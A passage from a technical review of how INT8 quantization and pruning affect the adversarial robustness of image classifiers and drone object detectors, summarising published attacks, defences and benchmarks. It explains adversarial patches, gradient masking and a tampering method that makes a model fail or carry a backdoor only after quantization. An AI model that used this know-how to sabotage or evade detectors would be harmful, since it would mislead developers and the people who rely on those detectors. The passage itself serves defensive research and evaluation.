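Researchers could separate the two readings by training one YOLO family, from nano to extra large, with the same recipe. They would adversarially pretrain every backbone on ImageNet, then train each detector for several lengths of time, with and without a robust teacher. The attacks would have to be adaptive and use the same ε, number of steps and patch sizes throughout. The most informative measurement would be robust accuracy on both training and new images. If the nano model couldn't resist attacks even on its training images, however long it trained, it would be too small. If it resisted them there but failed on new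 images, it would need more data. If its robust accuracy on new images kept rising with longer training or a better teacher, the present results would understate what a compact detector can do.

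## What quantization does to robustness

Even if a nano detector were trained to resist attacks, a drone would often run a converted copy. Conversion to INT8 slightly changes almost every number in the network, which could weaken or strengthen an attack. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, often quantized to 1 to 5 bits, much coarser than the 8 bits of a typical onboard detector.

### From 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers

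To store a number r as an 8-bit integer q, the conversion software divides it by a scale s, rounds the result, adds an offset z and clips the sum to the range of an 8-bit integer:

q = clip( round(r / s) + z, −128, 127 )

The integer q stands for the value s · (q − z), where the scale s is the step between neighbouring values and the offset z, known as the zero point, shifts the range for numbers that aren't centred on zero. With s = 0.05 and z = 0, the integers cover values from −6.40 to 6.35. The number 0.52 becomes 10, which stands for 0.50. The number 9.00 would need the integer 180, so the software clips it to 127, which stands for 6.35.

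The software can read the range of the weights directly from the model. The outputs of each layer, called activations, depend on the image, so the developer runs sample images through the network and records the values, a process called calibration. A wide range avoids clipping but makes every step larger. If a layer's largest activation is 12.7 and nearly all the others are below 6.35, the developer can set s to 0.1 and clip nothing, or set it to 0.05 and clip a few large values to get finer rounding.

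On the device, a layer multiplies integer weights by integer activations and adds up the products in a wider format, usually 32 bits. It then rescales the sum and rounds it to 8 bits for the next layer. The network therefore rounds intermediate values many times between the input image and the output.

Post-training quantization rounds the numbers in a finished model, so the weights have no chance to adapt. Quantization-aware training rounds them during training, so the weights can adjust. Rounding causes a problem in the backward pass because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which rounds in the forward pass but treats rounding as the identity function in the backward pass. Attackers can use the same method to compute gradients through a quantized network.

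### Why small changes vanish or grow

Quantization can erase a small adversarial change to an activation or enlarge it. With a step of 0.05, if an attack raises an activation from 0.50 to 0.52, the change disappears because both values round to 0.50. If the attack instead raises it from 0.51 to 0.53, the first value rounds to 0.50 and the second to 0.55, so the change grows from 0.02 to 0.05.

If the starting values are spread evenly and the rounding step is 0.05, a change of 0.02 crosses a rounding threshold in 0.02/0.05 = 40% of cases. Its average size after rounding is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, the same as before. Rounding therefore removes an attack in some places and enlarges it in others, without shrinking it on average. This can spoil a pattern of many tiny, carefully matched changes. It has little effect on a large change, since 0.62 becomes either 0.60 or 0.65.

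In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) write that quantization can remove an adversarial change or enlarge it, depending on the size of the change and the number of bits. Lin, Gan and Han described both effects in their 2019 work on defensive quantization. Bernhard and colleagues call the removal "value shift" and consider it one reason why attacks made at one precision often fail at another.

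An enlarged change then passes through the remaining layers. After ten layers, it would be almost 14 times as large if each layer multiplied it by 1.3, but only about a third as large if each multiplied it by 0.9. Defensive quantization is a training method that limits this growth by restricting how much each layer can enlarge a change in its input.

Jacobian regularization has a similar aim. It adds the penalty λ‖J(x)‖²_F to the training loss, where J(x) contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input value and ‖J(x)‖²_F is the sum of their squares. In *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues (2025) argue that quantization-aware training in QKeras already includes a layer-by-layer form of this penalty. Their argument relies partly on the derivatives that QKeras passes backwards through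 each layer, but ordinary training computes such derivatives too, and computing them doesn't make them small. They also mention the noise that rounding adds during training, which seems a more plausible source of robustness.

Both effects depend heavily on the number of bits. The range from −6.40 to 6.35 has 255 steps of 0.05 at 8 bits, 15 steps of 0.85 at 4 bits and 3 steps at 2 bits. Results for very coarse networks therefore probably exaggerate the effects of INT8.

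### Gradient masking

PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient of the loss. When a network rounds its activations, its output changes in jumps, and the gradient between jumps is zero. An attack can get stuck there even though a small change to the image would fool the network. The network then looks robust only because the attack had no gradient to follow, which is known as gradient masking.

Zeroth-order optimization (ZOO), an attack that needs only the network's output scores, is especially prone to this. It estimates the gradient by moving one colour value up and down by a tiny amount h:

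g ≈ ( f(x + h) − f(x − h) ) / 2h

Suppose a function f only rounds its input to steps of 0.05, and h is 0.0001. On a flat stretch, f(x + h) and f(x − h) are equal, so the estimated slope is 0. At a threshold they differ by 0.05, so the estimate is 0.05/0.0002 = 250. Neither estimate is close to the function's average slope of 1.

Bernhard and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers, using quantization-aware training at 1 to 4 bits. The table shows their 2-bit results as percent accuracy. FGSM is a single-step attack, and BIM is a form of PGD that starts from the clean image. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error. SPSA, like ZOO, needs only the output scores, but it varies all pixels at once and works better when the loss surface is uneven.

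| Attack | 32 bits | 2-bit weights | 2-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 88 | 87 |
| FGSM | 12 | 18 | 19 |
| BIM | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| SPSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ZOO | 0 | 0 | 83 |

BIM and Carlini–Wagner, which compute gradients with the straight-through estimator, reduce the fully quantized classifier's accuracy to 6%, and SPSA reduces it to zero. A test with ZOO alone would make the classifier seem almost immune. The masking appears only when the activations are quantized as well as the weights, as the staircase explanation predicts.

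Networks with 1-bit weights and activations had earlier had a reputation for robustness. In these tests, such a network was 66% accurate under FGSM and BIM attacks but 11% accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Gradient masking may also explain a surprising result for undefended classifiers in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025). Under 20-step PGD with ε = 0.03 (about 8/255), accuracy was 3.2% at full precision, 8.3% with post-training quantization and 52.6% with quantization-aware training. The last figure is close to the 54.3% that the adversarially trained WideResNet reached under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and it seems unlikely that rounding alone provides almost as much robustness as adversarial training.

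A convincing test of a quantized network would include an attack using gradients from the straight-through estimator, adversarial images made for the full-precision version, and a query attack that works even where small input changes leave the output unchanged. Only the lowest of the resulting accuracies is a useful measure of robustness.

### From 32 bits to 8 on a microcontroller

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested the 8-bit and 16-bit integer formats used on microcontrollers, which are far less powerful than a Jetson board. They applied post-training quantization to three small classifiers, one for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, one for detecting whether a person was in the picture, and one for identifying coffee plant diseases. At 8 bits, the CIFAR-10 classifier's clean accuracy fell only from 88.3% to 87.5%.

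The quantization format didn't allow exact gradients, so Costa and Pinto attacked the quantized networks with query attacks and with adversarial images made for the 32-bit versions. One query attack, Square, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that increase the error. The 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 82.3% when Square attacked it directly, but 29.9% on adversarial images made for the 32-bit version. The direct test therefore overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by more than 50 points. In a separate estimate, 70% of the gradient values were zero in the 32-bit version and 88% in the 8-bit version.

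The next table shows how well attacks on the 32-bit CIFAR-10 classifier carried over to its quantized versions. The second column gives the average change per colour value, in steps of 1/255, calculated from the total change that Costa and Pinto report. The other columns give accuracy in percent. EAD is a variant of Carlini–Wagner, and DeepFool moves an image just across the nearest decision boundary.

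| Attack made for the 32-bit version | Average change | 32 bits | 16 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.2 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 68.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest total change | 0.2 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 75.7 |
| DeepFool | 0.3 | 6.6 | 46.1 | 78.4 |
| AutoAttack | 0.8 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest maximum change | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.6 |
| Square | 2.8 | 6.1 | 37.4 | 29.9 |

The 8-bit classifier does well only against the first three attacks, whose average changes are about a quarter of an 8-bit step. An ordinary camera image has 8 bits per colour value, so it can't store a change smaller than one step. Costa and Pinto converted the attacked images to the precision of the target network, which probably erased much of the attack before the network processed the image. The first three attacks also stop as soon as they cross the decision boundary, so a tiny shift of that boundary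 can undo them. This would explain why even 16-bit conversion restores a third to a half of the accuracy.

AutoAttack and the second version of the Carlini–Wagner attack change the image only slightly more, and they reduce the 8-bit classifier's accuracy to less than 10%. An attacker who expects quantization can therefore overcome most of its effect by making a slightly larger change.

Costa and Pinto conclude that lower precision increases the distance between images and the decision boundary, making 8-bit networks generally more robust. Part of their evidence is that the Boundary attack, which uses only the predicted class, changed images by an average L2 (straight-line) distance of 0.19 at 32 bits and 1.38 at 8 bits. But AutoAttack's transferred images fooled the 8-bit network almost every time at an average distance of only 0.17, so the boundary must be much closer than 1.38 for most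 images. The Boundary attack probably failed to find the nearest point.

Both groups also blame poor transfer on gradient misalignment, meaning that the most damaging direction at 32 bits differs from the one at lower precision. They measured alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For CIFAR-10, Costa and Pinto report a similarity of 0.00 between the 32-bit version and both quantized ones. Yet AutoAttack transferred to the 16-bit version almost without loss, which would be odd if the gradients were really perpendicular. Misalignment may weaken some attacks, but it doesn't reliably stop them.

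Bernhard and colleagues tried to use poor transfer as a defence. On CIFAR-10, they ran a full-precision classifier alongside four quantized ones and accepted an answer only if at least four of the five agreed. The group answered for 87% of the clean images and was right about 90% of those. Of the Carlini–Wagner images made to fool the full-precision classifier, 60% either failed to fool the group or produced no answer. A drone would have to run five networks on every frame, and Bernhard and colleagues concede that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how it works.

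### Patches survive low precision

A patch can change a colour value by up to 255 steps, so rounding to 8 bits has little effect on it. Hanfeld and colleagues' patches still worked on a quantized network, though somewhat less well.

In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024) studied the effect systematically in image classifiers. They made patches with the LAVAN attack on 32-bit models and tested them on versions with fewer bits. On CIFAR-10, the patch measured 6 × 6 pixels, or 3.5% of the image. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. They used post-training quantization for Swin-S and quantization-aware training for the other networks.

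| Network and data | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 87.2 | 84.7 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 89.1 | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.7 |
| Swin-S, ImageNet | 91.8 | 62.1 | – | – |

At 8 bits, the patches' success rate falls by only 2 to 4 points on CIFAR-10 but by almost 30 on the larger ImageNet images, so quantization offers some protection against a patch made for the original model. The 2025 paper by Guesmi and colleagues reports an even larger drop for another patch attack, GoogleAP, whose success rate against VGG-16 fell from 95.8% to 41.8% after dynamic 8-bit quantization, which resets the activation ranges for each image. An attacker who knows the quantization format can make the patch on a quantized copy of the model, which would probably restore part of the success rate.

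Internal activations help explain why patch attacks still work after quantization. When Guesmi and colleagues compared first-layer activations at 32, 8, 4 and 2 bits, the patch area stood out strongly at every precision. The patch attack's gradients also changed less than PGD's, but their cosine similarity between 32 and 8 bits was only 0.28, so the strong activations seem a better explanation than the gradients.

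The patches didn't need exact placement either. On an 8-bit ResNet-56, their success rate fell from 83.2% to 80.7% when Guesmi and colleagues rotated them by 30 degrees, and to 80.8% when they moved them by 18 pixels in each direction. This tolerance would help an attacker, because a drone can approach a vehicle from any side. However, the tests used tiny images with one object each, not aerial photographs of distant cars.

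### Training against patches at several precisions

The 2025 paper by Guesmi and colleagues also proposes a defence, QADT-R (quantization-aware defence training with randomization). Ordinary patch training uses a single precision, and the resulting classifier did worse against patches made at a different one. QADT-R therefore varies the precision throughout training, in three ways.

First, it makes the patches inside a quantized network and rounds them together with the image:

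x_adv = Q_b(x) ⊙ (1 − M) + Q_b(p) ⊙ M

Here Q_b rounds to b bits, p is the patch, M is a mask with ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Second, every training step draws new precisions for the weights and activations from 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits. Third, the method adds random disturbances to the gradients during training so that the network doesn't come to depend on features specific to one precision.

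The table shows the success rate of LAVAN patches against an 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier and the classifier's clean accuracy, as percentages. The unfamiliar patches differed from the training patches in structure, size and precision. Double-win quantization is an earlier defence that switches between precisions at random. The table of clean accuracies does not include it.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of familiar patches | Success of unfamiliar patches |
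|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization-aware training only | 87.8 | – | – |
| Double-win quantization | – | 82.4 | 82.6 |
| Ordinary patch training | 84.6 | 46.7 | 73.7 |
| QADT-R | 84.3 | 24.2 | 26.7 |

QADT-R's advantage over ordinary patch training is largest for unfamiliar patches, at 47 points, and is 42 points on ImageNet. If these numbers hold up, QADT-R would suit drones well because it adds no computation in flight.

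These results call for caution, though. Clean accuracy drops by 3.5 points compared with plain quantization-aware training, while the paper claims a loss of less than 2. The trend with bit width is also inconsistent. In the main CIFAR-10 results, the attack success rate against QADT-R falls from 28.5% at 32 bits to 19.3% at 2 bits, but in the experiment that removes one component at a time, the rate against the complete method rises from 24.8% to 31.3%.

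The defense disturbs gradients to make patches harder to optimize, which could produce gradient masking instead of real robustness. The paper doesn't state alongside these results whether the patches were optimized on the defended classifier. An adaptive attack would have to optimize them on that classifier at several precisions, using the straight-through estimator and averaging out the randomness.

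### Quantized YOLO under noise and blur

Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, tested actual detectors, but with noise and blur instead of adversarial attacks. They used TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for compiling networks, to convert all five sizes of YOLO12 to INT8, with 1,000 COCO images for calibration. They ran the models on an RTX 2070, a desktop graphics card.

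The table gives each model's mAP50–95 (out of 100) on clean COCO images and the percentage of that score it lost on degraded images. Weak noise had a standard deviation of 10 to 30 on a 0–255 pixel scale, and strong noise 35 to 55. In the last three columns, the first figure is for FP32 and the second for INT8.

| Model | Clean, FP32 | Clean, INT8 | Loss, weak noise | Loss, strong noise | Loss, blur |
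|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40.5 | 33.3 | 24.5 / 29.4 | 59.3 / 60.6 | 13.1 / 13.2 |
| Small | 47.6 | 41.1 | 18.5 / 23.6 | 47.1 / 47.7 | 12.4 / 11.5 |
| Medium | 52.3 | 48.5 | 13.3 / 17.2 | 31.6 / 36.1 | 12.3 / 11.0 |
| Large | 53.5 | 50.8 | 12.0 / 18.4 | 29.7 / 30.0 | 11.6 / 11.7 |
| Extra large | 55.1 | 52.0 | 11.1 / 12.5 | 27.2 / 34.7 | 11.9 / 15.1 |

The nano model loses the most in conversion, dropping 7.2 points on clean images, compared with 3.1 for the extra-large model. INT8 also hurt the nano model more than the small one in Rey and colleagues' drone tests.

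Karimov and colleagues conclude that INT8 makes the detectors more sensitive to noise. For the nano model, this is mostly because the loss is measured as a percentage of the starting score. Weak noise lowers its score by 9.9 points in FP32 and 9.8 in INT8, but the INT8 version starts lower, so a nearly equal loss is a larger percentage. The large model does lose more points in INT8, 9.3 compared with 6.4 in FP32. Blur makes little difference to the comparison except in the extra-large model.

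Karimov and colleagues also calibrated each model with an equal mix of clean and degraded images, hoping to make it more tolerant of degradation. The nano and small models scored almost the same as before. The extra-large model became less sensitive to noise but lost 1.7 points on clean images.

FP16 looks like the safer choice on this hardware. It kept the accuracy of FP32 and was faster than INT8 at every model size, taking 2.2 ms instead of 2.6 ms for the nano model. INT8 was faster on Rey and colleagues' Orin Nano, but by less than 3 ms per frame. FP16 also rounds much more finely than INT8, so it should neither help nor harm robustness much.

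Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack because random changes partly cancel when a layer adds them up, while an attacker chooses changes that reinforce one another. The INT8 nano model keeps about 70% of its score under the weak noise, but undefended detectors in Li and colleagues' tests kept almost nothing under PGD with an ε of only 8/255. The noise results therefore don't show how an INT8 detector would fare against a patch or PGD. Based on the classifier results, a patch made for the published FP32 model would probably still work on the INT8 version, though perhaps less often.

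### Models that fail only after conversion

Quantization also creates a risk that has nothing to do with altered images. A developer who downloads a model usually converts it afterwards, and someone who tampered with the model could have prepared for that. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, trained classifiers to behave normally at 32 bits and fail at lower precision, using this loss:

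L = CE(f(x), y) + λ · Σ_b ( α − CE(Q_b(x), y) )²

CE is cross-entropy, f is the 32-bit network, and Q_b is the same network at b bits. The first term rewards correct answers at 32 bits. The second is smallest when the quantized network's loss equals α, which Hong and colleagues set to 5. At that loss, the quantized network gives the correct class a probability of e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%.

The tampered ResNet-18 classified 93.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 32 bits but only 10.0% at 8 bits, which is no better than guessing. An untampered ResNet-18 classified 93.6% correctly at both precisions. Rounding shifts each weight by at most half a quantization step, but the attacker can choose weights whose shifts all push the output in the wrong direction, much as the small pixel changes in a PGD attack add up.

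Such a collapse is easy to notice if the developer tests the compiled model and not just the original, but a backdoor is harder to find. In another version of the attack, ResNet-18 still classified 91.4% of clean images correctly at 8 bits. But when an image had a small white square in its corner, the network assigned it to the attacker's chosen class 99.2% of the time. At 32 bits the figure was 11.3%, so a backdoor test before conversion would probably miss the attack.

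Hong and colleagues tried several countermeasures on ResNet-18:

- Three quantization methods that reduce rounding errors or remove extreme values didn't prevent the loss of accuracy. One of them cut the backdoor's success rate to 25%, but only with a setting that clips large activations.
- Random noise added to the weights before conversion restored the accuracy to 92.0% at 8 bits but only to 13.1% at 4 bits, and the backdoor survived at both precisions.
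- Retraining all layers on a small part of the training data removed both problems. Accuracy at 8 bits was 93.4%, and the backdoor's success rate fell to 11.0%.

Retraining only the last layer did not remove the tampering. When Hong and colleagues adapted a tampered Tiny ImageNet model to CIFAR-10 this way, its accuracy fell from about 74% at 32 bits to 20 to 24% after quantization. A drone maker who trains every layer of a downloaded detector on aerial images may remove such tampering without knowing it was there, although the evidence comes only from classifiers. Freezing a downloaded backbone, which preserved most of the robustness in Li and colleagues' experiments, could preserve the tampering too.

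## What pruning does to robustness

Pruning shrinks a network by deleting parts of it and can remove 90% or more of the weights. The evidence on how this affects robustness comes from image classifiers, most of them tested on the tiny images of CIFAR-10.

### Single weights, whole channels and the 2:4 pattern

The simplest method is magnitude pruning. A developer trains the network, sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, and trains the remaining weights a little longer to recover the lost accuracy. This last step is called fine-tuning.

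Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. It is more accurate than structured pruning, but it leaves every layer at its original size, with zeros in place of the removed weights, and an ordinary GPU still multiplies by those zeros. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey and benchmark, note that it gives only a limited speedup without dedicated hardware.

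Structured pruning removes whole filters together with the channels they produce, so the layers become smaller. A layer with 64 input channels, 128 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 73,728 weights. Halving both channel counts leaves 18,432 weights and a quarter of the multiplications. Any edge GPU and most neural accelerators can use that saving because they process dense blocks of numbers.

NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs, which the Jetson Orin boards use, also support a compromise called 2:4 sparsity. In every group of four neighbouring weights, at least two must be zero. The chip stores the other two with their positions and skips the zeros, which can double the speed of the multiplications. For example, in the groups (0.9, −0.02, 0.4, 0.05) and (0.8, −0.7, 0.6, 0.1), unstructured pruning to 50% would keep the four weights largest in magnitude, 0.9, 0.8, −0.7 and 0.6. The 2:4 pattern drops 0.6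 and keeps the smaller 0.4, because each group can have only two nonzero weights.

Pruning saves less time per frame than these ratios suggest. YOLOv8n has 73% fewer parameters than YOLOv8s but was barely faster in Rey and colleagues' FP16 measurements on the Orin Nano. Moving data and starting each layer probably take much of the time in models this small, and pruning does little to reduce either. YOLOv8n did use clearly less energy per frame, so pruning may reduce a detector's energy use more than its running time.

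### Damage that clean accuracy doesn't show

An image counts as correctly classified whether it lies just inside the decision boundary or far from it. Robustness depends on how far images are from the boundary, and that distance can shrink a lot before any image is misclassified.

The effect of pruning on robustness can depend on how one measures the attack. Suppose a linear classifier adds up 100 colour values of 1, each with a weight of 0.1. The score is 10, and the L2 distance to the boundary is the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights, 10/1 = 10. Removing 75 weights reduces the score to 2.5 and the norm to 0.5. The answer is still correct, but the distance has halved to 5. However, pruning doesn't help an attacker who may change every colour value by up to ε. To reach the boundary, this attacker needs ε to equal the score divided by the sum of the weights, which is 10/10 = 1 before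 pruning and 2.5/2.5 = 1 afterwards, because there are fewer values left to exploit.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gave an early warning in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* that "over-pruning" can sharply reduce robustness while clean accuracy still looks competitive. They measured the average L2 change that the DeepFool attack needed to fool two published compressed networks for recognizing handwritten digits. For LeNet-5 with 99% of its weights removed, the average change was 1.74, 36% less than the 2.72 needed for the full network. Accuracy under the single-step attack FGSM also fell, from 78.9% to 67.9%. For LeNet-300-100 at 98% sparsity, the average L2 change needed fell by 20%, but accuracy under FGSM rose from 26.6% to 38.2%.

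These were undefended networks, so there was little robustness to lose. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on a small network, VGG4, with 75% of its weights missing from the start. The sparse network reached 92% of the full network's clean accuracy after ordinary training, but 74% of its robust accuracy after adversarial training with ε = 8/255. Larger networks lost less, but robustness still declined faster than clean accuracy, in line with the capacity argument. A developer who prunes until clean accuracy starts to drop may therefore have already lost robustness.

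### HYDRA: choosing weights under attack

Magnitude pruning assumes that small weights matter least. This can fail in an adversarially trained network, where a small weight may help to cancel an attack. HYDRA instead looks for the set of weights that gives the lowest loss on attacked images:

m* = arg min over m of E_{(x,y)} [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ ⊙ m) ], with at most k ones in m

The mask m has a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to remove, and ⊙ multiplies it with the weights θ one by one. A network with millions of weights has far too many possible masks to try, so HYDRA gives each weight an importance score and trains the scores:

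1. Adversarially train the full network.
2. Give each weight a starting score proportional to its value, scaled separately for each layer.
3. Freeze the weights. For each batch, keep only the weights whose scores are largest in absolute value, attack the resulting network with PGD, and update all the scores to reduce the loss. The update uses the straight-through estimator, since the step from score to mask has no useful gradient.
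4. Remove the weights with the smallest scores for good, taking an equal share from each layer.
5. Fine-tune the remaining weights with adversarial training.

Sehwag and colleagues spent 100 epochs on the first training, 20 on the scores and 100 on the fine-tuning. The table shows their results for VGG-16, a classifier with 15 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. The attack is 50-step PGD with ε = 8/255, and all figures are percentages.

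| Weights removed | Magnitude, clean | Magnitude, attacked | HYDRA, clean | HYDRA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 51.9 | 82.7 | 51.9 |
| 90% | 78.8 | 47.7 | 80.5 | 49.5 |
| 95% | 76.7 | 45.2 | 78.9 | 48.7 |
| 99% | 63.2 | 34.1 | 73.2 | 41.7 |

HYDRA's advantage in robust accuracy grows from 1.8 points at 90% pruning to 7.6 at 99%. It depends heavily on the starting scores, and with random ones, robust accuracy at 99% was below 37%. These networks were trained on 500,000 additional images, so the absolute figures are higher than in most other work. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the full network and the 95% pruned network by nearly the same amount, about 3.7 points, so the pruned network's robustness doesn't appear to come from gradient masking.

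A network trained from scratch with 99% of its connections missing reached only 24.6% under attack, so it helps to start with a large network and remove weights later. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem with spiking networks, which pass on brief pulses instead of continuous values. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, they found it infeasible to adversarially train very sparse spiking networks, so they converted an ordinary network that they had already trained and pruned.

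Two of Sehwag and colleagues' results are less encouraging for drones. At 99% sparsity, the already compact MobileNet-V2 kept only 26.4% robust accuracy and 39.7% clean accuracy, while the much larger ResNet-50 kept 45.3% and 73.9%. When they removed half of VGG-16's filters instead of individual weights, robust accuracy fell to 38.0% with HYDRA and 34.7% with magnitude pruning. Removing filters makes models run faster on ordinary hardware, but removing 50% of them caused a loss that unstructured pruning reached only at 99% sparsity.

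### HARP: choosing how much to take from each layer

HYDRA removes the same share from every layer, although some layers have much more to spare. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, present HARP, which learns the share for each layer together with the scores:

min over r, S of E_{(x,y)} [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ ⊙ M) ] + γ · max( n/(a·N) − 1, 0 )

S contains the importance scores, and r has one number per layer, which a smooth function converts into the share of weights that the layer keeps. Together, S and r determine the mask M. N is the number of weights in the full network, n is the number still in use, and a is the share that should remain. The second term penalizes the network for keeping too many weights. With 15 million weights and a target of 1%, the network should keep 150,000. If it still has 600,000, the penalty is 600,000/150,000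 − 1 = 3. The penalty reaches zero when the network is down to 150,000.

HARP starts from an adversarially trained network and removes an equal share from each layer. At first γ is small, so training mainly protects robustness. HARP then raises γ in steps until the network meets its target size, and keeps searching for better scores and shares at that size. A lower limit on the share kept in each layer prevents any layer from disappearing. The mask is final after 20 passes through the data, and 100 passes of adversarial fine-tuning follow. On ImageNet, Zhao and Wressnegger cut these to 5 and 25 passes.

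They tested both methods with AutoAttack, at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Network and data | Weights removed | HYDRA, clean | HYDRA, attacked | HARP, clean | HARP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | None | 82.9 | 45.3 | 82.9 | 45.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 75.5 | 40.9 | 80.1 | 45.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 34.6 | 24.0 | 63.8 | 34.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | None | 60.3 | 28.8 | 60.3 | 28.8 |
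| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 90% | 49.4 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 22.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 99% | 27.0 | 10.1 | 34.6 | 11.2 |

On CIFAR-10, HARP removed 99% of ResNet-18's weights without any loss of robustness. The pruned network, with roughly 110,000 weights left, did about as well as the 1-million-parameter classifier that Takahashi and colleagues trained with a different method. But it keeps the width and depth of ResNet-18, so it would run at about the same speed as the full network on a Jetson board.

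On ImageNet, which is harder, HARP lost 8% of the clean accuracy and 22% of the robust accuracy at 90% sparsity, and 61% of the robust accuracy at 99%. These results are probably the better guide for detectors, because ImageNet's larger and more varied photographs are closer to the images a detector processes.

The learned shares account for much of HARP's success at 99% sparsity. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Zhao and Wressnegger measured robust accuracy under ten-step PGD of 46.7% when they learned only the shares, 39.8% when they learned only the scores, and 48.7% when they learned both. At 99.9% sparsity, the scores mattered more. HARP tends to prune the middle layers more than the first and last. A rival method, BCS-P, left only 2 of the 1,728 weights in VGG-16's first layer at 99.9% sparsity, and accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the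 early layers contribute most to robustness.

### The 2024 benchmark

Piras and colleagues reviewed more than 50 papers and found 26 methods meant to prune a network while preserving its robustness. Only nine had been tested with AutoAttack, usually on only a few of their models. The rest were tested mainly with PGD, in three cases with fewer than ten steps.

Piras and colleagues compared pruning methods under the same conditions, using ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They attacked every network with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 on the full test set. They could obtain working code for only ten of the methods. The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for unstructured pruning, in percent, and its second column shows when each method removes the weights. A method that prunes before training searches for a good sparse pattern and then trains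 only the weights in that pattern. The last two rows are simple baselines that the benchmark added.

| Method | Prunes | ResNet-18, attacked, 90% | ResNet-18, attacked, 99% | ResNet-18, clean, 99% | VGG-16, attacked, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | After training | 45.4 | 45.5 | 83.1 | 42.0 |
| FlyingBird | During | 46.5 | 42.0 | 75.4 | 40.5 |
| HYDRA | After | 43.3 | 38.8 | 72.2 | 35.6 |
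| RADMM | After | 43.7 | 37.2 | 71.2 | 31.3 |
| RobustBird | Before | 43.4 | 37.1 | 69.4 | 37.5 |
| TwinRep | During | 42.9 | 36.1 | 65.0 | 38.5 |
| Li20 | Before | 41.3 | 31.4 | 59.4 | 31.2 |
| MAD | After | 41.1 | 29.3 | 58.9 | 25.9 |
| PwoA | After | 45.4 | 29.0 | 76.3 | 15.4 |
| RST | Before | 14.3 | 15.2 | 48.9 | 14.8 |
| Magnitude, equal shares | After | 39.7 | 30.0 | – | 27.5 |
| Magnitude, LAMP shares | After | 42.2 | 37.0 | – | 33.1 |

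HARP and FlyingBird come first at 99%, and both choose a separate share for each layer. FlyingBird keeps removing weights during adversarial training and restoring others in their place. The last row is the most useful for a practitioner, because LAMP calculates the layers' shares from the weights with very little computation, and plain magnitude pruning with these shares beats five of the ten methods at 99% on both networks. But Zhao and Wressnegger found that LAMP's shares made HYDRA worse on ImageNet, so they aren't safe to use everywhere.

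The ranking of pruning methods also depends on the dataset and the size of the perturbation. On SVHN, HARP's ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 34.4% at 99% sparsity, behind TwinRep's 43.4%. Under a separate attack that searches for the smallest successful change to the image, HARP was the most robust to small perturbations, FlyingBird to those around 8/255, and HYDRA to larger ones.

Piras and colleagues compared the robust accuracy that three earlier papers reported for four methods under PGD with their own AutoAttack results at the same or similar sparsity. The papers' figures were higher in all 17 comparisons, by 1.7 to 6.4 points. The usual gap between the two attacks probably accounts for most of this, because the unpruned ResNet-18 in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests also scored 4.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The claims were inflated but didn't collapse as AARD's did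 for detectors. HARP's claims held up well, and in the closest match both its own paper and the benchmark reported 45.5%. Piras and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published CIFAR-10 results for RST and MAD, falling short by about 15 and 5 points, and they invited the developers to submit their original models.

For a drone, the four methods that can remove whole filters matter more. These are their accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

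| Method | ResNet-18, 50% | ResNet-18, 90% | VGG-16, 50% | VGG-16, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep | 45.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 | 42.1 |
| HARP | 42.7 | 41.6 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| RADMM | 42.7 | 37.3 | 39.7 | 31.8 |
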